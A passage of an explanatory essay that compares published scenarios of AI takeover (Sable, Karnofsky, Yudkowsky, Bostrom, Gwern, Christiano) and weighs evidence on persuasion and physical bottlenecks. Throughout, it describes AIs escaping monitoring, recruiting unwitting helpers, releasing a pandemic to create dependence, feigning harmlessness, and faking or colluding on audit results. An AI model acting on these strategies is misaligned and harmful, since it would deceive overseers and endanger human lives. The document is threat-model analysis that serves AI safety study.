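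Sable spends the next two months gathering money and human helpers. Its copies befriend isolated people, run scams, and earn legitimate wages as remote freelancers, using generated video to pass job interviews with employers who don't know they are hiring an AI. Sable also influences lobbyists, supplies tools to criminal organisations, promotes robotics research, and has a human intermediary install some advanced robots in a remote barn. It tries to get into biology laboratories in several ways at once, including bribes, funding for questionable labs abroad, and lobbying for more laboratory automation.

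The AI's human helpers at this stage are scattered, and each does a small job. They couldn't run a power station, but they don't need to, because the ordinary economy still supplies electricity.

### A pandemic that makes everyone a helper

After another three months, Sable's main worry is that someone will build a rival. It sabotages several companies but can't reach some military laboratories whose networks are cut off from the internet. It looks for a way to weaken humanity without losing the power stations and data centres it still depends on, and settles on a disease for which it can supply the cure.

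The virus comes from an institute in San Francisco, where a researcher believes he is making something beneficial. It causes a mild, cold-like illness and, about a month later, up to twelve kinds of cancer. By the time the authorities understand this, it has spread around the world. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the twelve cancers. But Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after working on a patient's genome for an hour, so people run it on every suitable chip in the world. Within a week, researchers double its speed.

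Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. AI researchers have died in unusually large numbers because many were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. With so many jobs unfilled, nobody objects to automation any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. After another year, a shrinking population maintains the infrastructure alongside the robots. These intervals add up to about three years, which is when Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It then becomes a superintelligence and moves on to new physical technology.

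The catastrophe therefore comes long before self-sufficiency. Unlike Consensus-1, Sable starts killing people while humans still staff every power station and chip plant. It keeps its supplies running mainly by controlling treatment. If electricians and chip engineers fall ill, Sable can help them first. The survivors also have a strong reason to keep the data centres powered, since the cures come from there. The deaths are spread over years, which gives Sable time to replace workers with robots job by job.

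Sable doesn't have to recruit anyone at this stage. Lee doubted that people would put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece, and said he hoped they wouldn't. In the Sable story, the people have cancer and would probably die if they refused.

The point of no return probably falls in those first six months. A government that became suspicious could still order the data centres shut down, but it would have to tell millions of patients that their treatment had ended. Sable never needs to turn openly against people while they can still fight back.

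### How much of this order the book is committed to

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI has to use human proxies. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they were trying to write an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the opening of the scenario's first chapter to the events of its last, without the helpers, the virus or the robot factories. They call the ending their best guess according to what's physically possible, but they don't make that claim about the middle.

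The middle of the story does answer the narrower question of how an AI might manage if it couldn't become a superintelligence straight away. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) treats the story as an argument that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. That understates the ability of Sable, which could prove the Riemann hypothesis overnight. The order is still unusual because Sable, unlike Agent-5, makes its great leap in intelligence only after the first robot factories exist.

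Some of Sable's special abilities may not matter much to the order of steps. AI in Context retold the story in a video and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Sable thinks better when it runs on more machines, as though 200,000 brains were sharing one memory. In the video, Sable is many separate copies that reason in text, like scaled-up versions of current models. AI in Context thinks such models might be enough for a risky scenario without a major breakthrough in design.

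### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Sable is well ahead of every other AI in its world. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could win by sheer numbers. He supposes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason" and considers only whether they would succeed.

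He takes his figures from an earlier report by Cotra on the computing power that advanced AI would need. If training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number would grow.

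The result depends heavily on how much more compute it takes to train an AI than to run one. If there were only 200,000 AIs, the number of Agent-3 copies OpenBrain runs, and they worked at ordinary human speed, Karnofsky's comparison with whole populations would not hold until there were many more of them.

People could also switch the servers off. Most of them are in a few places, which an army could attack once everyone realised what the AIs were doing. Karnofsky's AIs therefore need human allies to get them what he calls an AI headquarters, a property where they can safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. The AIs might trick or threaten these people, or make a sincere offer along the lines of "we'll treat you better" once AIs are in charge. They could give an ally a profitable invention and ask him to buy land and servers with the proceeds. He would be the legal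 owner of everything, so the authorities would have little reason to look closely.

The AIs could also get such a place without allies. They might fake their work records so that a company's own data centre served as the headquarters while its owners believed the machines were making money. Or they might make a deal with a government. From there they would buy more property, recruit more people and arm themselves, until attacking them looked as unattractive as attacking a small, well-defended country. Even then, outsiders might not know how serious the threat was.

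Restricting the number of AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky considers a world with plenty of computing power and very few human-level AIs, which he describes with Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system helped by a few people could then multiply without much competition for servers. To outsiders, it might look like a group of people renting machines to trade stocks.

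Karnofsky's order runs from human allies to a protected headquarters, then to robots and weapons, and finally to an open break in which AIs everywhere join in. It includes no plague to make people dependent, although he thinks the AIs might develop biological weapons. The headquarters doesn't have to be self-sufficient either. It could buy chips from human-run plants until the attack, and might still get them afterwards. Karnofsky counts humans as defeated if they have been "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and enslaved people could continue to staff the plants.

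By July 2025, Karnofsky was stressing an even quieter strategy. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a hostile AI's best plan might be to do nothing at all. It would be helpful and honest, and people would put it in charge of more and more. An AI that could wait like this would have little use for secret allies. Karnofsky also guessed that many of the AIs' obstacles would lie in coordinating with one another across companies, whereas his 2022 argument had assumed they could coordinate.

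### Could the helpers keep a secret?

A secret gets harder to keep as more people know it. If each of 300 helpers had an independent 1% chance of going to the police, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. In both stories, the AI limits the danger by telling its helpers very little. The San Francisco researcher doesn't know whose plan he is carrying out, and a man who signs a lease for a client may know only that the client pays well and prefers email. Helpers like these could reveal much less to the police than people who knew they were part of a conspiracy.

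Unwitting helpers still leave evidence, and in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) finds it hard to believe that nobody in the Sable story traces it to an AI. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but always blame human hackers, and nobody ever suspects an autonomous AI, even during the years-long plague that follows. Kraus considers this unrealistic today and even more so in a world that already has AIs of Sable's ability. He also objects that, in the story, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically and no meaningful AI regulation exists.

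Yudkowsky and Soares briefly address some of this in their online supplement. They made Galvanic fairly careful in order to challenge Sable, but not careful enough, partly because they find that realistic. On whether a world that met Sable later would be better prepared, they write, "We can hope so." To the suggestion that public alarm would grow as AI improved, they reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus quotes this reply and says that assessing such a broad claim would take a separate book.

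Kraus is most persuasive about the months before the outbreak, when an investigation could still lead someone to switch off the 2,000 chips. Suspicion after the outbreak would achieve less, because the suspected AI would be treating the patients. But it is still odd that nobody in the story voices any suspicion, since the whole world is watching Sable-mini and an arrested researcher says his AI suggested the project. His computer logs complicate his defence, since they show that the model repeatedly warned him against it.

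### Defection, bad luck and rivals

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that any plan of this kind depends on humans, who are hard to predict and control, and that combatants with enormous advantages sometimes lose. The book it reviews draws a sharp line between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, instead expects a period in between when an AI might win and might not. An AI afraid of being retrained would have a motive to strike during that period, while its chances were still poor.

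Sable guards against bad luck by trying many things at once. If a bribed scientist changes his mind, it still has the foreign laboratory and the lobbying campaign. This works as long as the failures are unrelated. But one well-documented confession could lead investigators to search everywhere for the same pattern, and several of Sable's plans would then fail together.

The same reviewer asks why copies of an AI should cooperate at all, since identical twins often don't. In the story, Sable arranged this during training, but that doesn't address other companies' AIs. Kraus expects that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents, some of them checking other models' emails and outputs for signs of malice. Such scrutiny would make Sable's freelancing and fundraising harder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to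 keep these agents on the human side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think and needn't be perfect to prevent large-scale collusion.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, makes a more basic objection in her essay *More Was Possible*. She says the takeover story depends on AI going quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book gives little argument for such a jump. Most people working on AI safety expect several competing AIs that become more capable over years, which would give humans many chances to catch them. In response to an earlier version of the essay, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on a fast jump, but Collier disagrees.

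The order of events in the plot partly supports him. Sable improves itself only at the end, so it works through people for years without runaway self-improvement. But this still requires Sable to escape, in one night, the monitoring that had worked on earlier models, and then to stay ahead of competitors until the plague. If three other companies had released comparable systems that month, Sable might have had to make a deal with them or hurry.

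### Would the chip plants survive the plague?

An epidemic can kill the people an AI depends on before the AI can treat them. Sable chooses who gets treated, but the disease spreads indiscriminately and kills a tenth of the population in the first six months. A chip plant might have twenty people who are each the only one who fully understands some machine. If each has a 10% risk of dying, the plant has an 88% chance of losing at least one of them. Sable can improve those odds by treating them first, provided it knows who they are and someone gets them to a clinic in time.

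Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, restarting the plants would take decades. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AIs on the workers' unwritten knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks and learn the rest by trial and error.

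Her replies fit the end of the Sable story better than the middle. The outbreak comes within about half a year of Sable's training, before the labour shortage has forced anyone to automate, so AIs would have had little time to learn the work from the people who do it. But Sable doesn't need new chips immediately. It gets nearly all the existing ones during the crisis, and researchers double Sable-mini's speed, which in effect doubles the number of chips. This supply might be enough for a year or two of poor production, but it wouldn't help if the grid failed or a plant in Taiwan closed for good. Karnofsky's AIs avoid this risk for as long as they stay hidden, because the economy that supplies their headquarters remains healthy.

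### Experiments on persuasion

Both stories assume that AIs can get people to do things, though Karnofsky himself has doubts about how much persuasion skills would add. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a million extra scientists would speed up a field considerably, while a million extra persuasion experts would achieve "not very much". In his view, the big effects found in studies came largely from asking people about matters they had never thought about, and effects on behaviour were tiny. He was far more worried about AI companions, because an AI already close to someone would be well placed to make that person an ally.

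In the largest of the experiments on opinions, published the same month, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on an earlier GPT-4o experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

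Two of their results count against a Sable that plays on each person's private weaknesses. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Making models bigger also helped only modestly. On the fitted trend, a hundred times more computing power in training would add about three points. Using many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extrapolating from these models to something like Sable is risky, but there is no evidence in these results that persuasion becomes irresistible as models grow.

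AI already persuades people better than professionals do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who shifted them by 6.9 points. AI was also better than people from the same canvassing firm at getting participants to give money to charity.

A changed opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while the control group discussed a neutral topic with a model. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8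 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations in the first experiment rose by only eight pence.

These effects on behaviour are larger than Karnofsky had led his listeners to expect a year earlier. The results also make the opinion studies less useful as evidence about recruitment, because the conditions that changed minds most did not produce the most signatures. Facts moved opinions but were not especially good at getting people to sign, and eight quite different strategies all raised signing by between 16 and 24 points. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for helpers would probably do better to find people who want roughly what it is offering than to convert the unwilling, which is consistent with the human allies Karnofsky describes.

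Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI for money, and the actions required very little of them. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a paid survey may be getting people's attention. Sable-mini wouldn't have that problem, since the public uses it every day.

### AI clients and paid work

Paying people is simpler than persuading them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a language model that asked its audience on X for money to rent a server. It now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. A lack of money evidently won't reliably stop an AI, although this model asked in public and its donors knew they were giving to an AI.

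AI agents can already pay people to do physical tasks through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than a hundred countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Registration shows only that someone would consider working for an AI client, not that they have done so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that early measurements found both use by software and several kinds of abuse, but warns against generalising from a single platform over a short period. Regulators would also find it hard to spot a harmful project split into many harmless-looking errands.

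The café and shop with AI managers show that people will take instructions from an AI in an ordinary job. All of this is much less than Sable and Karnofsky's AIs get their helpers to do. Running a headquarters would mean dealing with employees, neighbours and tax inspectors for years, whereas an errand takes an afternoon. Sable's story also relies on people with rare skills, such as the virologist, who have careers to lose. After the plague Sable hardly needs persuasion or wages, so the evidence is mainly relevant to the early months, when it has few helpers and could still be caught.

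Average effects may be a poor guide to those months. An AI that approached 100 million people would find 1,000 helpers if one person in 100,000 agreed. The other 99,999,000 would have refused, and any of them could tell a friend or a journalist. No experiment has measured how many people would agree or how many would tell someone, because none has asked participants to do anything secret, illegal or lasting.

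## From software superiority straight to new physical technology

An AI as capable as Agent-5 might not need ministers or robot factories. In the oldest of these sequences, a superintelligence invents tiny machines or engineered organisms that copy themselves from common materials and supply whatever industry it wants. Sable's story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends similarly, after about three years of working through people. Yudkowsky had published a much shorter route seventeen years before that book.

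### Yudkowsky's week

Yudkowsky (2008) sets out this route in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He starts with the speed of thought. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at half a millionth of the speed of light. Physics would therefore allow a brain that computed a million times as fast as a human one, completing a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

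Yudkowsky expects an AI that initially depends on human hands to look for the quickest way to build faster tools. He compares its position to that of a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few microns a second. Its people would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. For the AI, he suggests molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by moving molecules into place. In 1992 the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second.

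Yudkowsky's path to such machines has five steps.

1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into shapes with a chosen function.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools at least one person into mixing the deliveries.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside.
5. This machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

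He guesses that all this might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein problem. He presents the path as an example rather than a forecast, calling it "strictly something I am thinking of" and first warning about the false appeal of detailed stories. He claims only that a much faster thinker would find some path at least this quick, and would switch to another if someone blocked the first.

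The AI ends up with "rapid infrastructure", Yudkowsky's term for the means to change the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machines would provide it because their basic operations are fast and because they could copy themselves from atoms, which are precise, ready-made parts. He writes that an AI with such machines wouldn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. The sequence therefore skips state capture and needs only one human proxy, who handles some vials.

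Yudkowsky also explains why so few stories take this form. Many people picture a superhuman AI as a human genius who patents inventions and plays the stock market. A genius makes a good villain because the heroes can still win. He thinks a more accurate picture is a civilisation from centuries in the future, or a different species whose methods we would understand about as well as a wolf understands a gun. The different species may be the best of the three pictures, but nobody can write a detailed story from it.

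The chapter also considers the opposite order, in which a careful international consortium develops molecular nanotechnology first and keeps the dangerous parts under control. Extremely powerful tiny computers would be among the technology's earliest and safest-looking products, and with enough computing power somebody could build an AI by brute force, without understanding how it worked. By then, people would already have done the physical research that the AI would otherwise have had to do itself.

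### Bostrom's four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the sequence more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014). His conclusion doesn't depend on any particular technology, and he says we can reach it "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that the AI would use.

In the first phase, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. People still supply the hardware, the electricity and most of the ideas. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI does most of the improving. In this phase the AI gains what Bostrom calls superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. One superpower is technology research, which could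 yield military force, surveillance or space transport. Another is economic productivity, which would pay for the rest.

In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be harmless, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the last phase, overt implementation, it no longer has to hide and pursues its goals openly.

Covert preparation comes first because the AI can think of a machine before it has one. At the end of the second phase, the AI may know how to make itself independent, but it still runs on computers that people can switch off, so it waits for the same reason as Agent-5. Once it has the machines, it has much less need for secrecy. Yudkowsky's AI would have to keep its secret for only about a week, instead of two and a half years.

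Bostrom's conclusion depends on two conditions: the AI has no intellectual peers, and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Both are more plausible if everything happens quickly. A rival company three months behind would not have a comparable AI in time if the first AI needed only a week to prepare, but it would catch up if the preparation took five years.

### How much of the physical stage Gwern shows

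The 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes the software half of this order almost day by day. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts an experiment one evening and goes out drinking. The model, HQU, trains on a huge range of games, websites and texts, including stories about Clippy, an evil AI whose goal is to make paperclips. HQU notices that its situation resembles Clippy's, begins to act as Clippy would, and copies itself to an outside server.

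Clippy then considers hiding for years or decades, which would give it the best chance if nobody had noticed the escape. But it has only one copy and assumes that any competent developer would already be hunting for it, so it decides to hurry. The researcher is actually asleep, and Gwern calls the decision Clippy's biggest mistake. An AI preparing in hiding may not know whether anyone is looking for it. Agent-5 avoids this problem by staying inside the company and reading the staff's messages.

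Over the following week, Clippy steals money, rents computing power, spreads to about a billion devices and destroys a government supercomputer that has detected it. On Wednesday people work out what is happening, and on Thursday they shut down large parts of the internet, too late to stop Clippy from finishing a successor. By the second Friday, the successor is at least as good as the best human minds at almost everything.

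Gwern covers the physical stage in one paragraph. He imagines a mixed population of nanomachines, loosely modelled on living cells, that spread, copy themselves and coordinate without central direction. Each runs a neural network of about 10,000 parameters. He rules out a single virus-sized machine that could take any molecule apart, citing thermodynamics and chemistry. He doesn't say who made the first nanomachines, what they consist of, where they got their energy or how many earlier designs failed.

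A little earlier, Gwern mentions in half a sentence that the AI is also manufacturing hardware suited to its own needs, but names no factory. The internet shutdown has just caused a global recession, which would make it difficult to buy chipmaking equipment. Within a month, the AI's computers are permanently safe and it has turned its attention to the stars. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have nothing under them.

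Gwern introduces the story as an exercise in imagining a fast takeoff that uses only known kinds of neural networks and scaling effects, and supports it with an annotated bibliography. It should therefore count as an argument about software. Even if readers find the first week convincing, the story gives them almost no reason to believe the events of the next three weeks.

### Why outsiders would have little to cut off

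If the machines did exist, the AI could stop depending on people very quickly. If a gram of them doubled in mass every day, it would grow to about a million tonnes in forty days. A shortage of energy or materials would eventually slow this growth, but probably not while the whole project was still small enough to fit in a garage.

Agent-5's economic zones cover large areas and take in shipments from the ordinary economy, so a suspicious government could blockade them. Karnofsky's AIs need land, servers and staff for their headquarters. In Yudkowsky's version, the authorities could arrest the helper, stop the DNA order or switch off the data centre, but they would have to do it within days, because machines that copy themselves from sugar, air or soil don't depend on ordered supplies.

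The DNA supplier is the most promising of these targets because it is a company with records. Slashdot quoted an email from David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on proteins, saying that "the only surefire way to avoid problems" is to log all DNA synthesis. If a worrying virus or other agent appeared, investigators could search the log for its source. That would help against a careless laboratory or a human terrorist. But the search would come too late to stop a plan that takes a week, so suppliers would have to check each order before making it.

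The data centre would remain a weakness longer than the rest. A vat of self-copying machines doesn't make the AI self-sufficient until the machines can also generate power and make computers. Yudkowsky gives this stage only a phrase in his fifth step, although it includes most of an industrial economy.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The week in Yudkowsky's scenario leaves time for very few experiments. He notes that some laboratories in 2008 promised to deliver within 72 hours. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience that as more than 8,000 years of waiting, but only two such deliveries fit into a week, so the first or second design has to work. If the AI needed fifty rounds at three days each, one after another, they would take five months no matter how fast it thought, and five hundred rounds would take about four years.

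Critics with a background in chemistry doubt that an AI could do so much by calculation alone. With common approximations, the time needed to predict the behaviour of molecules from quantum mechanics grows as the third or fourth power of the number of atoms, so a system ten times larger takes between 1,000 and 10,000 times as long. Faster methods exist, including some that use machine learning, but researchers have to check them against measurements, and nobody has measurements of a kind of machine that has never existed. This field also has very little of the data that AI had in enormous amounts in the areas where it has advanced most.

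Games are a poor guide for the same reason. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at Go in less than a day, and Gwern's narrator mentions this to make the overnight training run believable. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules and could lose millions of games without harm. A failed laboratory experiment uses up time and material, and may not show what went wrong.

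More than thirty years after Drexler's analysis, nobody has built a molecular factory of the kind he described. His designs would need extraordinary precision. A device with 10¹⁵ atoms would contain a million faults even if only one atom in a billion were misplaced. Some people conclude that the idea is physically unworkable, and others that too few engineers seriously tried. The lack of a result so far is consistent with either explanation.

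The sceptics were wrong about protein folding, however. They used to object that a protein has so many possible shapes that finding the right one might be beyond any practical computer. Defenders of Yudkowsky's scenario replied that evolution improves proteins one mutation at a time, which would be impossible if every small change scrambled the shape unpredictably. They concluded that the problem must have regularities that a clever program could exploit. DeepMind built such a program, AlphaFold. Fortune (2021) reported that it won the field's regular prediction contest in 2018, and that two years later the organisers said a redesigned version had essentially solved the problem of predicting protein structures.

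AlphaFold's success only partly supports the claim that thinking can replace experiments. The program can save a biologist months of work with X-rays, but it was trained on a large collection of structures that biologists had spent decades working out with X-rays and similar methods. No comparable collection exists for self-copying machines. Predicting the shape of a known protein is also easier than inventing one that does a chosen job, which is what the first of Yudkowsky's steps requires. No nanotechnology followed within a week of AlphaFold, which suggests that folding was only one of several bottlenecks. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since there was no superintelligence to take the other four steps.

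There are stronger arguments than AlphaFold that an AI could need fewer rounds of experiments. It could test a million variants in parallel, so that one round replaced thousands. It could restrict itself to designs that are easy to predict, such as stiff, slow-moving parts that simple mechanical calculations describe well, and improve efficiency later. It could also read every published experiment and notice important results that the experimenters had overlooked. Each of these would reduce the number of rounds, perhaps by a very large factor, but nobody has shown that together they would reduce it to two.

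Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long AIs would take to develop a given technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. Epoch AI wants people to choose a technology, define it precisely, state what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimate how long they would need. It knows of only one public attempt, which concerns solar power.

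This kind of reasoning has sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make the point and that a full list of failures might look much worse. It also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could as well. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, people who expect nanotechnology would at least have to say which extra ability makes the difference.

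Published guesses about how long this would take vary widely. Epoch AI quotes Cotra as expecting a vast population of superhuman AIs to reach molecular nanotechnology or something similar after a year or two, compared with Yudkowsky's week. An AI that had to wait that long would need electricity, spare parts and laboratory staff in the meantime. It would probably direct human workers, a stage that *The industrial explosion* also expects before autonomous factories or nanotechnology, and its scenario would start to resemble Agent-5's or Sable's.

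### Surviving on what people leave behind

Some researchers think a superintelligence could do without both nanotechnology and an automated economy. They expect a sudden jump in ability, often called "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which criticises the idea, defines foom as an AI going from the capability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Others use the word for a jump that takes up to two years. They expect it to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, which a small group discovers while the world still looks much as it does now. They also expect the algorithm to be efficient enough to run an AI with human-level abilities on a single gaming graphics card.

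If the last assumption is right, people have already made enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs, so the AI could let industry collapse and rebuild it later at its own pace.

In one scenario, every human dies at once, leaving a single AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses and use each set to run another copy of the AI. Later they break into data centres. Solar panels last about thirty years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. The robots repair one another and build new ones from scrap.

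Eventually the AIs have to make chips, but they could use a much simpler method than TSMC's. Electron-beam machines draw circuits directly with a beam of electrons. They are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines and can draw finer lines, but they are too slow for a commercial plant to depend on. An AI with no competitors could fill several square kilometres with these machines and accept the slow production.

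Sceptics answer that the electricity grid would fail within days of humans disappearing, and that robots would start breaking down within weeks or months without spare parts. Some think that unless AIs had already automated the economy, it would take them 300 to 3,000 years to sustain robot production. When defenders point out that the solar panel isn't connected to the grid, at least some sceptics concede that this AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and with difficulty.

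The two sides still disagree mainly about how much computing power the first dangerous AI would need. A grid failure is only an inconvenience for an AI that fits on one graphics card, but an AI that needs a data centre stops when the backup generators run out of fuel. The leading models of 2026 are closer to needing a data centre. An AI that can't run elsewhere also has less reason to escape rather than stay put, as Agent-4 does.

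The thought experiment also favors the AI by removing all the humans without any effort on its part. In a real conflict, some people would survive for months or years, and they could smash solar panels with a hammer. Relying on two robots is also very risky, since an accident that disabled both would end the project. An AI that had prepared for a year could have thousands of robots in different countries. That would put it in a much stronger position, but it would again need factories, money and time.

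### Protein design and automated laboratories in 2026

AI can now do part of Yudkowsky's first step. It designs proteins that don't exist in nature, including some that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a virus. Many of the designs still fail when a laboratory makes them, so researchers order a batch, test all of it and keep what works. That is a good way to find a drug, but a machine with a hundred new parts would need all of them to work together. Even if each part had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all hundred did would be about one in 40,000.

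Automated laboratories address the shortage of experiments directly. In the most advanced ones, software controls which liquids robots mix and which samples they measure, and a model uses the results to choose the next round of experiments. These laboratories can run overnight and do many tests at once. People still stock the chemicals, fix the robots and handle problems the designers didn't foresee. Some waiting is also unavoidable, because cells take time to grow.

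Self-copying is possible, since every bacterium does it using cheap ingredients. Even simple bacteria rely on hundreds of genes, though, and engineers who want an unusual organism normally modify an existing one rather than design one from scratch. An AI that did the same could skip much of the work that Drexler's machines would need, but it would then have to get from organisms to industry. Proteins mostly work in water at mild temperatures, while people make chips and turbines from silicon and metal at temperatures that would destroy any protein. Getting from proteins to that kind of manufacturing would take several generations of intermediate machines, which nobody has designed.

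The AI might grow its computers from living tissue instead of making them from silicon. Brains show that such tissue can support intelligence using little more than food and oxygen. But an AI that runs on graphics cards would have to develop both the nerve tissue and a version of itself that could run on it. In the meantime, it would still depend on the electrical grid, existing chips and people to restock the laboratory's freezers.

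## An automated economy first, with control lost afterwards

An AI wouldn't need to develop its own industry in a laboratory, or trick people into staffing it, if companies had already automated the power stations and chip plants to save money. Roughly this happens in scenarios by several researchers. People build autonomous industry openly, with investors and building permits, and lose control of it later, or so gradually that they never agree on when it happened.

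### Judging the machines by their results

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the pattern in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. He started from the fact that machine learning is much better at goals people can measure quickly than at goals they can't. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented, and investors can see their wealth on paper more easily than they can find out how much control it gives them.

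As AI takes over more work, companies, police forces and legislatures get better at producing good figures. For a while, people notice when the figures stop reflecting the real goal, and they choose a better measure. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about it, so they rely on more machine learning to correct it, which also has a measurable target.

Investors still own the companies in this story, and the companies are more profitable than ever. But when they try to use their profits to change something, their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Some states do slow down, and they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Voters push for reform without knowing what to change. Educated people can't agree on whether anything is wrong, because everyone is getting richer and the growing influence of AI looks a lot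 like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when people broadly agree that things have gone badly wrong.

He also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. Small failures would occur, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. If people are good at catching these early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into doing more. At some point society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have much less reason to behave well, and a war or natural disaster could set off a cascade of failures.

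The point of no return in this ending comes when people can no longer manage without the machines. Christiano doesn't discuss who would repair the power stations after the cascade. To outlast this sudden ending, the AIs would probably need something close to autonomous industry, whereas people could lose influence gradually while still going to work every day.

A more detailed story on the same theme begins with a construction boom. AI systems run warehouses, shipping and building sites. They design factories and the robots for them, and they choose investments using audits by other AI systems. New chip plants go up at unprecedented speed. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like. They fear that falling a few years behind China would make their country irrelevant, so they prioritise keeping the boom going.

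Managers soon stop understanding why robots are designed as they are, and judge them by their results. Sometimes the machines fake the results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages sent from it. People respond sensibly by penalising any deception discovered later and by adding cameras, satellites and a second layer of auditors to check the first. After that, few problems come to their attention.

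For part of this story, people could still shut everything down and leave the factories idle while experts worked out what they were for. They don't, because a country that did so alone would lose its military position, and its own AI systems can show it convincing forecasts of that outcome. Later, even an inspector who takes a factory apart can't tell whether it makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI. The machines openly break with human control only at the end, perhaps three years or perhaps thirty after the world first became strange. They seize the sensors and data centres, make sure they will always receive good reports, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

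### The production web

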